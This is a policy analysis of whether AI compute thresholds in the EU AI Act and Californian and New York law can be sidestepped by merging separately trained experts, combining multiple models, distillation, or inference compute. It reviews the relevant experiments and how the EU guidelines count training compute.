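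A larger set of 64 experts, with 350 million parameters each, performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and used 2,565 chip-hours instead of 6,144. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) reports that a 2023 extension of the method showed that the best number of experts rises with data and compute. This suggests that splitting becomes more useful as projects grow.

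However, separate training looks better when compute is measured in chip-hours than when it is measured in FLOP. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained an ordinary MoE model from the same seed, using slightly more chip-days than for their joined model, and it scored 47.3, only 0.6 points lower. Separate runs spend less time on communication, so the joined model processed more than twice as many tokens in that time. By the formula, the joined model used about 45% more FLOP after the seed, so it had no clear advantage over the ordinary MoE model on the measure that thresholds use. Its lead over the dense model is more solid, because those two used nearly the same number of FLOP.

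The result of Shi and colleagues' first comparison also depends on what they held fixed. At equal compute, the ordinary MoE model was trained on only half the data. When they trained it on all the data, using twice the compute, it scored 51.5, well above the joined model's 47.8. In their second comparison, the joined model used two and a half times as much computation to answer as the dense model.

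Morrison and colleagues compared their joined model with a full retraining on all the new data, without matching compute. The retrained model scored 50.5 on average and the joined model 49.1. Most of the difference was in code, where the retrained model scored 59.6 and the joined model 49.9. The joined model scored higher on safety (94.0 against 90.4), perhaps because the later stages of a single training run can damage what the model learned earlier.

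In experiments that compared joined and single models at equal compute, results ranged from a tie to a modest win for the joined model. But only Li and colleagues did as much as half of the training separately. In the other experiments, both models started from the same long training run, and the researchers tested whether a developer can split the training that follows. Kumaresan, for example, trained each specialist on about eight million tokens, starting from a model already trained on roughly 21 billion.

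### What joining preserves

Joined models mostly keep the skills of their parts. In Morrison and colleagues' experiment, the mathematics expert scored 55.8 on its own subject and the joined model 56.2. For code the scores were 50.4 and 49.9, for tool use 46.4 and 45.6, and for safety 94.6 and 94.0. However, the joined model needed most of its experts active, scoring 48.2 overall with four of the five but only 36.8 with three.

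The same figures show that a joined model can be good at everything its parts are good at without being better than the best part at any one thing. In Kumaresan's experiment with models of 410 million parameters, the joined system's error on code was 1.8791, the same as the code specialist's, because the router sent nearly all code to that specialist. The single model did worse on code and science but better on fiction, where it seems to have benefited from the other subjects.

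Shi and colleagues built a joined model that outscored all four of its experts on two benchmarks. On AGIEval, a set of questions from admission exams, it scored 45.8, while no expert scored above 41. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 47.1 and the best expert scored 45.4. The model's router can pick a different combination of experts in each layer, so knowledge from several experts can contribute to one answer. On code, the joined model scored 17.3, below the code expert's 22.4.

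This matters for a threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities. If a developer splits training by subject, all the training on one subject, such as virology, goes into a single expert that is below the threshold. Where the joined model only matches its best expert, it will be no better at virology than the virology expert alone. To get more ability in one subject, the developer would have to split that subject among several experts. In the closest test of this, Li and colleagues divided their text at random instead of by source, and the ensemble's perplexity was 18.9, worse than the dense model's 16.3.

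### How far experts can drift

Experts that have trained apart for longer are harder to join. Each run changes the model's internal representations, so a block from one run may no longer work with the outputs of the layers around it. This is clearest with the simplest way of joining them, which is to average all their parameters. Li and colleagues got perplexities in the thousands when they averaged experts that had not started from the same trained model. Morrison and colleagues averaged dense models given further pretraining on different subjects, and the result scored 6.5, far below the 31.3 of the model they had started from. Without that extra pretraining, the averaged model scored 36.9.

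Routers avoid much, but not all, of this damage. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a version without the frozen partner scored 38.8, against 46.7 for the full method before router tuning. Kumaresan found that the joined system's improvement over the starting model peaked at 17.7% after 5,000 steps of separate training and fell to 14.7% after 20,000. When he froze the first four layers, the improvement after 20,000 steps was still 17.0%. Starting the specialists from different stages of the same training run did less harm, reducing the improvement from 10.4% to 9.4% in a test on mixed text, although the router's choices between specialists became less clear-cut.

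Two further papers also report problems with merging separately trained experts. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes the failure of merging to fully specialised experts drifting into incompatible regions of parameter space. It proposes training each branch on a mixture of all the objectives, weighted towards one. In one variant, the developer also merges the branches several times, restarting from the merged model. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of a small model that makes decisions instead of writing text, measured how much of the separate specialists' gains survived in one model. The best method of merging parameters without tuning on the test questions kept 64% of the gains, 56 percentage points less than joint training. Averaging the specialists' predictions also fell short of joint training.

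A shared seed, frozen layers and repeated merging all help because they keep the experts similar. But each moves training back into a shared model or limits what the experts can learn alone, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to stay below a threshold. There is least evidence for the splits that would save most under the formula above, which have a small seed and long separate runs.

Li and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Without any seed training, their ensemble of 1.3-billion-parameter experts had a perplexity of 15.6, better than the dense model's 16.3. An ensemble combines only final predictions, so the experts' internal representations do not need to agree. On unfamiliar kinds of text, though, seed training lowered the ensemble's perplexity from 17.8 to 16.3.

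### From these experiments to the thresholds

The largest comparison with a single model is Shi and colleagues' version built on OLMo 2. It used 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU threshold and less than a five-hundredth of California's. No experiment shows whether the pattern continues up to 10^25 FLOP.

One reason to expect a limit to what joining can achieve is that it puts blocks side by side without adding layers. A model that Shi and colleagues join from seven-billion-parameter experts has the same 32 layers as the seed and still represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. If some abilities need a deeper or wider network, adding experts will not supply them. The same view appears in work on hardware guarantees. Kumaresan trained a single model of 1.4 billion parameters for the same 6,000 steps, and it improved on the best specialist by 10.9%, compared with 7.7% for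 the system joined from three models of 410 million. This suggests that size helps, but it doesn't show that a single model is more efficient, because the larger model used more than three times as much compute in those steps.

However, a part that stays below the EU threshold can still be large and capable, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. A developer could use a model of that class as the seed and train each expert on a different subject. The result would probably be capable because the seed already is, and the experts would improve it in their subjects. But it would also be very large, since eight sets of experts of DeepSeek-V3's size would have more than five trillion parameters to store.

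The third premise is therefore plausible in a weak form. A developer can split the later part of training by subject and expect about the same average result as from a single run, at least at the scales researchers have tried. No comparable evidence supports the strong form, in which parts that are each below the threshold combine into a model with abilities that otherwise take a run well above it. The fourth premise already fails in the EU for this kind of model, because the Commission's guidelines add together the compute used to train the merged parts.

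## Several complete models used as one system

A developer can combine models without merging their weights. In a multi-model system, the models stay complete and separate, and ordinary software passes requests and answers between them. Because the models exchange only text, they don't need to share an architecture or seed, and different companies may have trained them at different times. Since no weights are merged, there is no risk of a failed merge, but it is also unclear whether the Commission's rule for merged weights helps a regulator here.

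### Routers, ensembles and agents

Suppose a user asks for a program that calculates monthly loan payments, with an explanation in French. An MoE model chooses experts separately for each token, so the code and the French text can pass through different experts in the same network, and no single expert handles the whole request.

A router between complete models picks one model for the entire request. If a user asks for code and an explanation in French, the router might pick the model that is best at programming. That model would then write the French explanation too, and the other models would not run.

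In an ensemble, every model writes its own full answer. If the user asks for a number, such as the monthly payment on a loan, the software can take a majority vote. When the models write three different programs, there is no majority, so another model reads all three and writes a combined version.

Several agents can divide a task. An agent is a language model that works in several steps, often with tools such as web search. One agent could write a program, a second could run it and report errors, and a third could write an explanation. The agents may be different models or copies of one model with different instructions.

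Developers also combine these forms. *Mixture-of-Agents*, described below, is an ensemble whose members take one another's answers as input. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a trained router that selects agents based on the context.

A system that only routes requests can cover more subjects than any one member, but it can never answer a given request better than its best member would. To equal a stronger model, several weaker ones would have to vote, merge answers or work together.

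### Mixing models or asking the best one again

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that capability can be split across several complete models. Its system arranges six openly available models in three layers. In the first layer, all six answer the request independently. In the second, each reads all six answers and writes a new one. In the third, a single model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B, combines the second round of answers into the final reply. One request therefore takes 13 model calls.

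AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often a judge based on GPT-4 prefers the answers being tested to those written by an earlier version of GPT-4, using 805 typical user instructions. The system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and 51.3% for the best of the six models alone. This score is a better measure of how helpful a reply looks than of whether the system can solve problems that none of its member models can solve alone. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also grades, the system scored 9.25 out of 10, just above GPT-4o (9.19) and just below GPT-4 Turbo (9.31).

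Wang and colleagues credited part of the gain to variety. In a two-layer version, combining answers from six different models scored 61.3%, while combining six answers from one model scored 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, suspected that this depended on which model did the repeated answering. They had the same Qwen model combine six answers from WizardLM-2 8x22B, the strongest of the six models, and scored 65.7%, against 59.1% for the two-layer mix. This was also slightly above the original three-layer system's 65.1%, with seven model calls instead of 13. Wang and colleagues had also scored higher than their own two-layer mix, at 63.8%, when WizardLM supplied all the answers. Their 56.7% came from a weaker model.

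Li, Lin and colleagues then tested mixing under more favourable conditions, with three small models: one general, one for mathematics and one for code. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers each. In mathematics and in code, none beat six answers from the specialist in that subject. The best mixture in each subject also scored below a single answer from the specialist, with 67.6 against 69.6 in mathematics and 47.0 against 49.5 in code. This was partly because the general model, which was weaker than the specialists at both subjects, combined the answers.

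Mixing scored higher only on a test that pooled the three subjects, and only slightly. The best mixture scored 60.0, and the best single model, queried repeatedly, scored 59.7. Based on the same figures, a router that always identified the subject and queried the right specialist would have scored 61.7 with one call instead of seven. Real routers make mistakes, so 61.7 is an upper limit.

Across about 70 mixtures, the combined score depended more on the average quality of the models than on their variety. Variety did help when the models were about equally good. Adding a second model of similar strength to a combination of 30 answers from one model raised accuracy by about two percentage points, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

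A developer with several models below a threshold would therefore usually get the best results by querying the strongest one repeatedly. This still raises capability without further training, but it makes the other models, and therefore splitting capability among models, largely unnecessary.

### Which tasks gain from several agents

Answering one instruction is a narrow test, because agents can also divide a long task among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team consisted of copies of one model and had the same computing budget as the single agent it was compared with. The agents in a team worked independently, debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or both debated and reported to a coordinator.

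| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best form |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

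The financial tasks gained because they divide easily into separate parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines the findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team used much of its budget on messages about these three steps. Averaged over all tasks and team forms, the change was −0.3%. The rows on software bugs and the command line are the least certain because each set-up attempted only 20 tasks.

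Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that strong models have less to gain from teamwork. It is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because it also suggests that a weaker model could gain a lot on a task it mostly fails, if the task divides well.

In the financial results, weaker models working as a team outperformed stronger models working alone. Google's models averaged 28% alone and 74% under a coordinator, far above the 46.5% that OpenAI's stronger models averaged alone. OpenAI's models also improved under a coordinator, to 79%, so they stayed ahead when both companies' models worked in teams. These figures are rough, because the paper's averages for the three companies' teams do not match its overall average.

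Teams of different models did no better. In a small additional test of 13 mixed teams on web search, those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Those that debated scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger member.

### Holding the computation equal

Much of the earlier enthusiasm for multi-agent systems came from comparisons in which they used far more computation than the single agent. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while working out an answer. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as who was born in the city where a certain film was shot. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the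 smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, for example, a 70-billion-parameter model answered 38% of one question set correctly as a single agent and 30% to 33% in the five multi-agent setups.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write on the basis of C. Then:

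information about Y in M ≤ information about Y in C

Messages derived only from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text does, and they may contain less. A team of models can still outperform a single model when the text is so long or cluttered that the single model uses it poorly. A model with different training can also add knowledge that is in neither the text nor the first model. The limit on derived messages therefore counts against teams of copies, but it does not rule out gains from combining models trained on different subjects.

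Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. They contained 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model and the study also reported a baseline that drew several answers. Against that baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared. Voting explains much of this. Across 14 pairings of models and tests in one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote over five independent answers 74.7%. The nine studies are not a random sample, because six set out as sceptical audits. One of the other three found a small advantage for agents at roughly comparable computation.

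His own experiment used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a difficult multiple-choice exam. A Mixture-of-Agents scored 7.2 percentage points lower than voting with the same number of tokens, and debate scored about the same as voting. He then split the evidence for each question among five agents, so they had to pool it to find the answer. They answered 18% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, while a single call with all the evidence answered 92.5% correctly. The model is small and old, and better ones probably share information more reliably.

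None of these experiments compares several models trained below 10^25 FLOP with one trained well above it. They do show that much of the improvement credited to collaboration comes from using more computation to produce an answer.

### Computation at the time of use

Training thresholds exclude that computation, known as inference compute. For a single answer, it is tiny compared with training compute. At two FLOP per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 7.4 × 10^14 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. Even using 10,000 times as much on one important question would take only 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold.

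The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this could undo compute thresholds altogether. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on earlier estimates that ten times more inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. From these he takes a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training compute ≈ training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

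A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it were given 10,000 times its usual inference compute. This uses a multiplier of 0.7, which gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. At the low end of the estimates for the multiplier, 0.5, the model would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP, and at the high end, one trained with 10^28 FLOP.

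Multi-model systems multiply inference compute by much smaller factors. The original Mixture-of-Agents makes 13 calls, slightly more than a tenfold increase, which the rule would convert into about six times more training compute. Even that estimate assumes a mixture uses the extra computation as well as a single model can, which the resampling results make doubtful. Adding agents also uses more tokens. In application-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that total token use kept rising with the number of agents, and that use per agent was lowest at about eight.

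Ord names several limits. Many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference compute, so an older model could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Newer models can go further, as OpenAI's o3 showed when its scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold range of inference compute. The benefit is largest on tasks where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think. One of the two studies behind the rule of thumb used board games, which meet both conditions, so the rule may overestimate the benefit for other tasks.

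The computation needed to run the system is another limit, which grows with use. A million of the compute-heavy answers above would take 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the computation that trained DeepSeek-V3. Few companies could offer such answers to all their customers, but a developer or a well-funded attacker might need only a handful.

A regulator could try to count inference compute toward the threshold, but Ord points out that the total would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Popular models would cross the threshold through heavy use. For example, a model with DeepSeek-V3's active parameters would pass 10^25 FLOP after producing about 135 trillion tokens, even if it only answered simple questions.

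### A threshold for models and a product made of several

The EU threshold in Article 51 applies to a general-purpose AI model, which the AI Act distinguishes from an AI system. Under the Act's recitals, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The two are easy to confuse. Even Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note written when California's SB 1047 was still a proposal, describes the figure as a threshold for a "general-purpose AI system".

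The difference between a model and a system hardly matters for a product built on one model, because that model provides nearly all of the product's capability. It matters more for GPT-5, which OpenAI described at its launch in August 2025 as a single system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for difficult ones, and a router that chose between them. A regulator applying a threshold for models has to assess each model in the system, even though users saw only one name.

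OpenAI did not publish training compute for these models. Suppose it had trained the two separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. Their combined compute would exceed the EU threshold, but neither model would exceed it alone. The product only routes each query to one of the two models, and OpenAI could have released each on its own without crossing the threshold. Applying the threshold to the models individually would therefore miss little beyond the convenience of having both in one product. If either model had exceeded the threshold, the duties would have applied to that model, whatever else the product contained.

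Suppose OpenAI changed the software so that the reasoning model planned a task, several copies of the fast model carried out the parts, and the reasoning model checked the results. Both models and their training compute would stay the same. But the product might now do things that neither model could do alone, as the coordinated teams did in financial analysis, and testing each model separately would not reveal this. A company could make such a change in an afternoon, long after any estimate of training compute was final.

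The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold partly addresses systems made of several models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, and another model might count as a tool. But the Commission would still be designating a particular model, and it may be hard to say which one when the models have equal roles.

Compute thresholds are even harder to apply when the company that assembles the system trained none of its parts. Wang and colleagues took their six models from five developers. One of these models, Llama 3 70B, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on the formula for dense models and Meta's figure of 15 trillion training tokens, so Meta owed no notification for it. None of the five developers helped combine the models or controlled what the combination could do. Harned concludes that it is unclear how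 compute thresholds would apply to such a system. A duty based on company size would not solve the problem either, since the assembler may be a small firm or a single user with accounts at several providers.

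## Which computation the law adds together

Whether a developer can stay below a threshold by dividing its training depends on which computation the law counts toward the finished model. The EU has the most detailed rules, set out in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, one of the Act's recitals, and an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. California and New York rely on short statutory definitions.

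### The EU rules in order

Article 51(2) applies the threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Under Recital 111, this total covers the computation for all activities and methods meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first long run on general data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

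The recital counts computation only if it serves the model's capabilities and takes place before deployment. The inference compute of a multi-model system does not count because it is used after deployment.

In the annex, the Commission turns the recital into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any compute that directly updates its parameters. The Commission chose a broad rule because training methods change too quickly for a complete list. For its lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters.

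Paragraph 121 of the guidelines matters most for split training. When a developer creates a model by combining weights (parameters), for example by merging or averaging them, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model. The same applies when a developer builds existing weights into a model, for example by training them further. So a developer who joins separately trained experts has to add up their training compute, and one who starts from another company's finished model has to include that model's training compute.

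Under paragraph 120, a developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including the compute for any data it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts.

Paragraph 122 lists what developers may leave out:

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
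| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the model itself | Yes |
| Training of weights that the developer merges, averages or starts from | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that grades answers during reinforcement learning | No |
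| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the parent, or teacher). Merging and distillation both pass on what an earlier model learned, but the Commission counts the earlier model's training compute only when the developer reuses its weights, as in merging. A student can therefore learn a great deal from its parent without the parent's training compute counting toward the student's total.

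The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Estimating the compute of a sparse model

Developers may choose any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. Those who estimate from the model's design multiply the number of passes through the network during training by the number of operations in each pass. This counts only operations performed, so an MoE model's idle experts add nothing to the total. The Commission offers the shortcut 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters, only for "some dense" large language models. For DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, the shortcut would overstate the total about eighteenfold. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic does not lower its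 total.

The final annex does not mention mixture-of-experts models, but an earlier draft did. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, published that draft for comment in April 2025 as *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft defined P in the shortcut as the number of parameters active in each pass, so the formula also suited sparse models. It listed "the Mixture-of-Experts technique" as one way of combining several smaller models, whose training compute the developer would then add up.

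That description fits separately trained experts but not ordinary MoE models, whose experts were never separate models. The final version avoids the mistake by referring to merged and averaged weights instead. But it also drops the draft's formula for MoE models, so their developers have to work out the count from the general method. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technical change makes it necessary, but no revised version appears to have come out by October 2026.

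More detailed advice comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, that does not represent the Commission's views. It recommends counting only active parameters in sparse models. An estimate from chip records needs no such adjustment, but it cannot separate two activities that share a chip, such as training one model and generating data with another. A developer who has to count only one of them needs to run them on separate hardware or calculate the compute from the model's design.

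Erben and colleagues also give a correction for frozen parameters, which the developer uses during training but does not change. These take about four FLOP per token instead of six, because the computer skips the last step of working out how to change them:

C ≈ (4 × all parameters in use + 2 × parameters being trained) × D

With FlexOlmo, a data owner trains fewer than half of the parameters in use, so the ordinary formula would overstate the run's compute by more than a fifth.

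Long inputs have a smaller effect on the compute estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation that includes attention over long inputs gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more than the simple formula.

Whether compute is estimated from a model's design or from its hardware can matter more than any of these details. In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. At that ratio, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method would be estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, which would put it over the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report both figures and regulators to use an average. The Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they document their assumptions.

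### What California and New York count

California's SB 53 applies its threshold of 10^26 operations to a "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The total includes computation for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping a run just below it and labeling the rest fine-tuning.

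The vetoed SB 1047 was weaker on this point. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, it would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations. A model initially trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 9 × 10^25 would have stayed outside the bill.

SB 53 has no rules on merged weights, synthetic data or distillation. A company is a "frontier developer" only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The law is therefore much easier to apply to a single company than to a group whose members each train one part.

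The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute had cost more than $5 million. The state has since amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so fine-tuning and other later modifications should count in much the same way in both states.

### Eight experts from one starting model

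Suppose that a developer trains a starting model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, makes eight copies, and trains each copy as an expert with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute behind any one expert is:

2 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Each expert alone is well below the EU threshold. The developer then joins all eight into one model. If the starting model counts once, the total is:

2 × 10^24 + 8 × (2 × 10^24) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

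The joining step adds more compute. In Branch-Train-MiX it took about 5% of the total, which here would be roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP and would bring the model's total to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Under paragraph 121 of the Commission's guidelines, the joined model is above the threshold because it contains existing weights. The paragraph mentions merging and averaging only as examples, so it can also cover joining experts, even though joining keeps their weights side by side instead of producing a single set no larger than before. The 30% margin doesn't help the developer either. If the true total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate within 30% of it must be at least 1.4 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

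The paragraph leaves open whether a shared starting model counts once or once per expert. Counting it eight times would give 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting it once makes more sense, since the chips performed those operations only once. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting it once for merged models. Both totals are above the threshold in this example, but in a smaller project one could be above it and the other below.

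However, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model when separately trained models are joined as a mixture of experts. In the example this gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. They argue that the combined model draws on abilities its parts already have and does not necessarily gain new ones. They admit that a developer could use the rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens. The rule is also hard to reconcile with their main principle, which is to count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters.

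The experiments on joined models mostly support adding together the compute used to train each part, since those models at least matched single models trained with about the same total compute. The sum also better suits the EU threshold's purpose of identifying generally capable models. Counting only the largest part would treat the joined model as no more capable than one of its experts, which can be about right for a single subject.

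Adding together the compute used for each part removes the advantage of splitting. With the same starting model and eight experts, the developer could use at most 10^24 FLOP on each expert, minus the compute needed to join them, to stay within the EU threshold. The joined model would then have used no more training compute than a single model at the threshold.

Neither California's nor New York's law would cover the model, because even 3.2 × 10^25 is less than a third of their threshold. If every figure were ten times as large, each expert would use 4 × 10^25 operations and the joined model 1.8 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. SB 53 counts any later fine-tuning of an earlier model, and all eight expert runs fit that description. A developer might argue that this wording refers to successive changes to one model, not parallel changes to eight copies. That argument looks weak once the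 copies are part of a single model, but the statute does not address it directly.

### Four variations on the example

If a developer trains all the experts of an ordinary MoE model together in one run, there are no separate computations to add together. A run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU threshold, and a run ten times as large also exceeds California's.

**Separate models behind a router.** The developer can also keep the eight models separate and send each request to one of them. Paragraph 121 then does not apply, because nobody has combined any weights. Training the code model did not add to the capabilities of the model that answers legal questions, so under the general rule on contributions to capabilities, each model probably has its own total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

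Another part of the guidelines supports adding the specialists' compute together. The Commission treats a model as beginning with a large pre-training run, and it counts all later development by the same company as part of that model. On a literal reading, the eight specialists are versions of one model because they come from the same pre-training run, and their training compute adds up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. However, the Commission seems to have had successive stages of development in mind, and it does not discuss parallel copies.

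Under the AI Office's draft guidelines, further training by the same company would have created a distinct model, for the duties on systemic risk, only if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The eight specialists used 2 × 10^24 each, so they would have counted as versions of one model. The final guidelines have no such figure, so the result is less certain. If the developer had instead trained all eight from scratch, each would have had its own pre-training run, and there would be little argument for treating them as one model.

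Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that work side by side. They reason that a set of models is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if no member has them. This reasoning is sound for a router that picks one model per request, but less reliable for agents that divide a task, since teams of weaker models outperformed stronger single models in financial analysis.

**A distilled model.** Here the developer uses the joined model as a teacher. Suppose that the teacher uses 40 billion parameters per token and writes ten trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps one trillion. At two FLOP per parameter, writing them takes:

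2 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

If the student's own training takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, its total is 2.8 × 10^24, a little over a quarter of the EU threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to about 2.2 × 10^25, but paragraph 122 excludes that training, so the student is below the threshold.

The teacher remains above the threshold, and the developer must notify the Commission if it is on the EU market. A developer might keep the teacher in-house and release only the student. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But recital 97, which exempts some purely internal uses, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It is unclear which provision would apply to a teacher that never leaves the company.

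**Experts made by different companies.** Suppose one company publishes the starting model, eight others each train and publish an expert, and a tenth downloads the experts and joins them. Under paragraph 121, the joined model's total is still 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but it is harder to say who is responsible for it. The Act places the duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

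If the companies work as a consortium, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider. Without coordination, the tenth company might count as the provider of a new model or as the modifier of an existing one. The Commission's indicative test for modifiers is whether they used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test assumes a single original, so the result here depends on which model counts as the original. The joining step of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is more than a third of the starting model's compute but less than a third of any expert's. A method such as FlexOlmo, which can join experts without further training, could reduce the joining step to almost no compute.

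If the tenth company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, a fixed threshold replaces the test. For originals without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP. The joining step easily exceeds it, so the company would be the provider of a general-purpose model. The guidelines presume that a modified model has systemic risk if the original was classified as having it, but none of these experts was. A claim that the joined model has systemic risk would therefore have to rest on its cumulative compute under Article 51(2) and paragraph 121.

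The AI Office's draft covered this more clearly. Under it, anyone who modified a model took on the systemic-risk duties if the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and they knew or should have known the original model's total. The Commission did not keep that rule. The broad definition of a provider probably still covers a company that publishes the joined model as its own product, but the draft would have left less room for argument.

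California's law would probably not cover the tenfold version of this case. The joined model would have taken at least 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single company would have used more than 10^26.

| Case | EU count and result | What the EU text settles | California, with every figure ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts joined by one developer | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above | Settled that the parts add up; open whether the shared start counts once | 1.9 × 10^26, probably above; the statute does not mention joining |
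| Ordinary MoE model | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above | Settled | 1.8 × 10^26, above; settled |
| Eight unjoined models behind a router | 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, below, or 1.8 × 10^25 together, above | Open whether they are one model or eight | 4 × 10^25 each, probably below; open |
| Student distilled from the joined model | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below | Settled for the student; open for a teacher used only in-house | At most 2.8 × 10^25, probably below; no rule on distillation |
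| Experts made by different companies | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above | Settled that the parts add up; open who is responsible | 1.9 × 10^26, but probably no responsible developer |

### Proposals by Pistillo and Villalobos

Pistillo and Villalobos made three proposals that are relevant to these cases, before the Commission published its guidelines and while the US executive order was still in force. No legislature has adopted their figures. They would correct the threshold when a technique saves training compute, so that models of equal capability get equal treatment.

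Their proposal on fine-tuning was for the United States, where the executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one step or in total. They derive this from the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. They take a 2% fall in prediction error as the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect, which takes:

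0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

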